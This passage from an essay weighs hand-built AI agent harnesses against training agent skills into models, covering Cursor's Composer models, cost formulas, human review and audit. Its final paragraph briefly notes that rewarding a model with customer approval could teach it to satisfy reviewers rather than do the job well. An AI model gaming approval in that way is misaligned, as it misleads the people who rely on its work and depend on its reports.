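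But this last argument applies at least as well to training many skills into one model. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers at the Chinese company Kuaishou built a coding model by first training separate specialists in software engineering, tool use, command-line work, web coding and general knowledge, then teaching a single model to combine their skills. Specialists are more likely to stay separate in the harness, where Guo and colleagues see a trend toward sending planning, coding and verification to different models.

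It is hard to say whether this counts against Drexler, who never excluded agents and considered end-to-end training compatible with the services model. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task using bounded resources in bounded time. An agent that moves the company's billing over a weekend and then stops would qualify, even if it did all the planning itself, so Drexler and Gwern could agree on that job. Drexler's argument is therefore about whether anyone needs an agent with open-ended goals, and it gives little support to full absorption.

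### Hand-built first, trained later

In 2023, participants in an online discussion disagreed about whether hand-built harnesses would come before trained agents. One had looked for a natural task on which a harness beat a well-written prompt and found none. Another suggested Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, as an example. Its harness describes the state of the game in text and runs code that the model writes, and the agent did worse when its designers removed parts of the harness.

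The second participant agreed that a trained agent could do better, but expected someone to build a passable harness first because training is expensive. A developer can also often make up for less training by using more computing each time the system runs. This participant thought the advantage of hand-built harnesses could last for a while but might eventually mostly disappear, especially in work that requires insight into a large body of information, which is hard to divide.

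The first participant suspected that people built harnesses mainly because they couldn't train the best models. To solve the same problem, OpenAI would probably use a lot of reinforcement learning and only a little scaffolding. In another discussion, someone who also expected end-to-end training to win proposed a bet on how much AI would rely on transparent task decomposition.

In software repair, the hand-built system Agentless led the open-source systems in mid-2024, but six months later OpenAI's o3-mini did much better working in a loop than following Agentless's fixed steps. Access to model weights also seems to have mattered, because product companies began to train their own agents once they could start from strong open-weight models.

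### A product company trains its own model

Cursor is the best-documented example. It began by selling access to other companies' models inside its editor. The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2* points out that this made Cursor compete with the companies it depended on and left it little freedom to set its own prices. To make Composer 2, Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it further on code. It then used reinforcement learning in the same harness its customers use.

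Some of this training taught the model to do its own compaction. The reward for the final result applies to every summary the model writes, so training discourages summaries that omit important information. Cursor found that the learned summaries led to fewer errors than summaries produced with a separate compaction prompt, and used far fewer tokens.

Programmers still had to correct the model by hand during training. When Cursor's model started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using the command line for everything, the company added rewards to discourage such habits. It also added a penalty for writing to-do lists and leaving them unfinished. Somebody had to notice each problem, as they would with a harness, but the correction went into the weights.

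The next table compares Composer 2 with the model it started from. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, as reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 in Cursor's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | not reported | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Training raised the SWE-bench Multilingual score in Cursor's harness by 8.6 points, but only to about the level Moonshot had already reported. Much of that gain may therefore come from learning to work in Cursor's harness. The gain on Terminal-Bench is harder to explain this way. The largest gain is on CursorBench, but Cursor built that test from its own engineers' work, which probably resembles the training tasks.

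Independent tests of the next version, Composer 2.5, are more useful for judging the economics. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an index of coding tasks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code at 67 and GPT-5.5 in Codex at 65. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. When all three models ran in Cursor's harness, Composer 2.5 did best.

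The prices customers pay may differ a good deal from what the models cost to develop and run. Moonshot paid for the original training of Kimi K2.5. Composer's low price suggests that a company can adapt an existing model to its own harness and sell it cheaply, but it doesn't show that training an agent from scratch is cheap.

A company that sells both the model and the harness can also learn from its customers. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that Cursor uses customers' interactions with the model as rewards and releases an improved version several times a day. This resembles Drexler's fleet of cars, except that the benefits go to a model that customers can use only through Cursor's products. No independent test has measured how much this training improves the model.

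Even so, Cursor said in April that a lack of processing power was holding back its models, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). In August SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in a deal that valued the company at $60 billion. Exame adds that SpaceX describes its strategy as combining data centers, models and the coding application. Training its own model made Cursor less dependent on its suppliers, but the cost of training led to its takeover by a company that owns data centers.

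### When training costs less

The following example uses invented numbers to show when training pays. Suppose a company wants its AI to work in N domains, such as billing, tax and software repair. A hand-built harness costs h per domain and has to be rebuilt for each generation of models. Training the same functions into the model costs T per generation and covers every domain. Training is then cheaper when

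N · h > T

If a harness costs $200,000 per domain and training the same functions into the model costs $20 million once, training is cheaper with more than 100 domains. A software company with one product would therefore build a harness, while a model developer with customers in hundreds of industries would train the model.

But training also needs practice tasks in each domain and a way to score them. If these cost e per domain, training is cheaper when

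N · (h − e) > T

If e is $150,000, the company would need more than 400 domains. If e is greater than h, training never saves money, however many domains there are. The figure for h should include only the parts of the harness that training replaces, since a trained agent still needs storage, permissions and a sandbox.

AI is making both approaches cheaper. Models can now rewrite a harness in a day or two, which lowers h, while Cursor uses earlier versions of Composer to set up practice environments for later ones, which lowers e. It isn't clear which cost will fall faster.

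Whether training saves money also depends on the number of jobs. A harness that votes, retries and checks uses extra computing on every run. If training cost $20 million and saved a dollar of computing per job, it would pay for itself after 20 million jobs. For a few thousand jobs, it would be cheaper to pay for the extra model calls, as the participant in the 2023 discussion expected. This is also why training can be worth the cost for a company like Cursor, which works in only one domain but handles a very large number of jobs.

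### What a reviewer costs

Artificial Analysis found that Composer 2.5 took 6.7 minutes per task on average, while Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code took 17.7 minutes at its highest setting. If a person then reviewed each result for six minutes, the review would take a quarter of the total time with Opus but almost half with Composer, as Amdahl's law predicts.

The difference in money is even larger. If the reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, each review costs $10, more than 20 times the $0.44 charge for Composer. A company would save money by paying $4.14 for a more expensive model if that cut review time by a little over two minutes. This weakens the economic case for putting a small, cheap model in an elaborate harness, at least when people check the results. The case is stronger when a program can check them, as with reading totals from millions of scanned invoices.

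A company that stops reviewing has to pay for the errors that reviewers would have caught. Suppose the agent makes a serious error in 5% of tasks and reviewers catch 39% of these, as they did in the earlier experiment with hidden errors. A $10 review is then worthwhile if an error costs more than

$10 / (0.05 × 0.39) ≈ $513

If the agent improves enough to make such an error in only 1% of tasks, the threshold rises to about $2,560. Companies will therefore probably drop reviews for cheap mistakes first and keep them longest for expensive ones, such as sending out 40,000 wrong invoices.

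Speed can also make mistakes more expensive. Gwern gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost it more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012. Firms in that business couldn't keep many people in the loop, so it was hard to find the problem and intervene before the losses mounted.

### Keeping the model replaceable

Customers also have reasons to keep functions outside the model. Cursor first became popular because developers could choose among different companies' models, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from the product on 12 November. OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull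 its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

Anyone who had built their work around an OpenAI model in Cursor had reason to worry, even though OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's traffic and OpenAI temporarily extended access on the day it was due to end. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November but kept its harness and continued to offer models from Anthropic and Google. SpaceX sells its own models, so its decision to keep offering rival ones suggests that customers value the choice.

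Parts of a harness can also move between companies' products. ITmedia's *SpaceX傘下のAIコーディングツール「Cursor」が「Grok Build」に刷新* (2026) describes commands that import permissions and hooks from Claude Code and resume sessions begun in Claude Code or Codex. A company that keeps its rules and records in this form can change models without losing them. This favors keeping records and limits outside the model, but the new model still does the planning.

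The new model may also be a poor fit for the old harness, as Claude Opus 5 was for Pi. Kuaishou's developers tried to prevent this by varying the harness during training, so that their model wouldn't depend on one set of tools or way of arranging the context. If this works well, customers could switch models freely even when much of the planning and recovery is in the weights.

Audit and liability are another reason to prefer fixed steps. Drexler argued that separate components let people test each part and monitor what passes between them. If a workflow rejects a customer's claim, an auditor can find the rule that led to the rejection. An agent's log may record its actions just as completely, but the reasons for its choices are partly in its weights. A company that expects to defend its decisions before a court or regulator might therefore choose a workflow even when an agent would be cheaper.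 This argument is plausible, and legal requirements for human oversight may strengthen it, but the market evidence from 2026 covers price and choice of model, not how much companies will pay for records they can audit.

### Jobs that nobody trains for

Some jobs are too rare to justify training a model for them. Only one company has this old database with discounts stored as negative invoice lines, and it will move its billing only once. Building a special harness for a single weekend's work would hardly pay either. The cheapest choice is probably a general agent, with a person making a few important decisions. The agent would have learned to investigate and recover from errors on more common jobs, in training that other customers had paid for.

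Hand-built workflows make more sense for a job that only one organization does but does very often. Suppose a tax office processes 100,000 copies of a form that no one else uses. Model developers are unlikely to train for that form, but the office can write the steps once and use them all year.

Other jobs are too hard to score. Advice on whether to enter a new market, for example, is hard to score because the result may take years to appear and depends on many things besides the advice. In the example above, e would be very large.

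Cursor partly avoids the problem by using customers' reactions as rewards. But people often confidently approve flawed work, so this training could teach a model to satisfy reviewers rather than do the job well. A harness has the same problem, because a programmer who can't specify what good advice looks like can't write a reliable evaluator for it. For these jobs, companies may have to keep paying for human judgment, even though it's slow and expensive.
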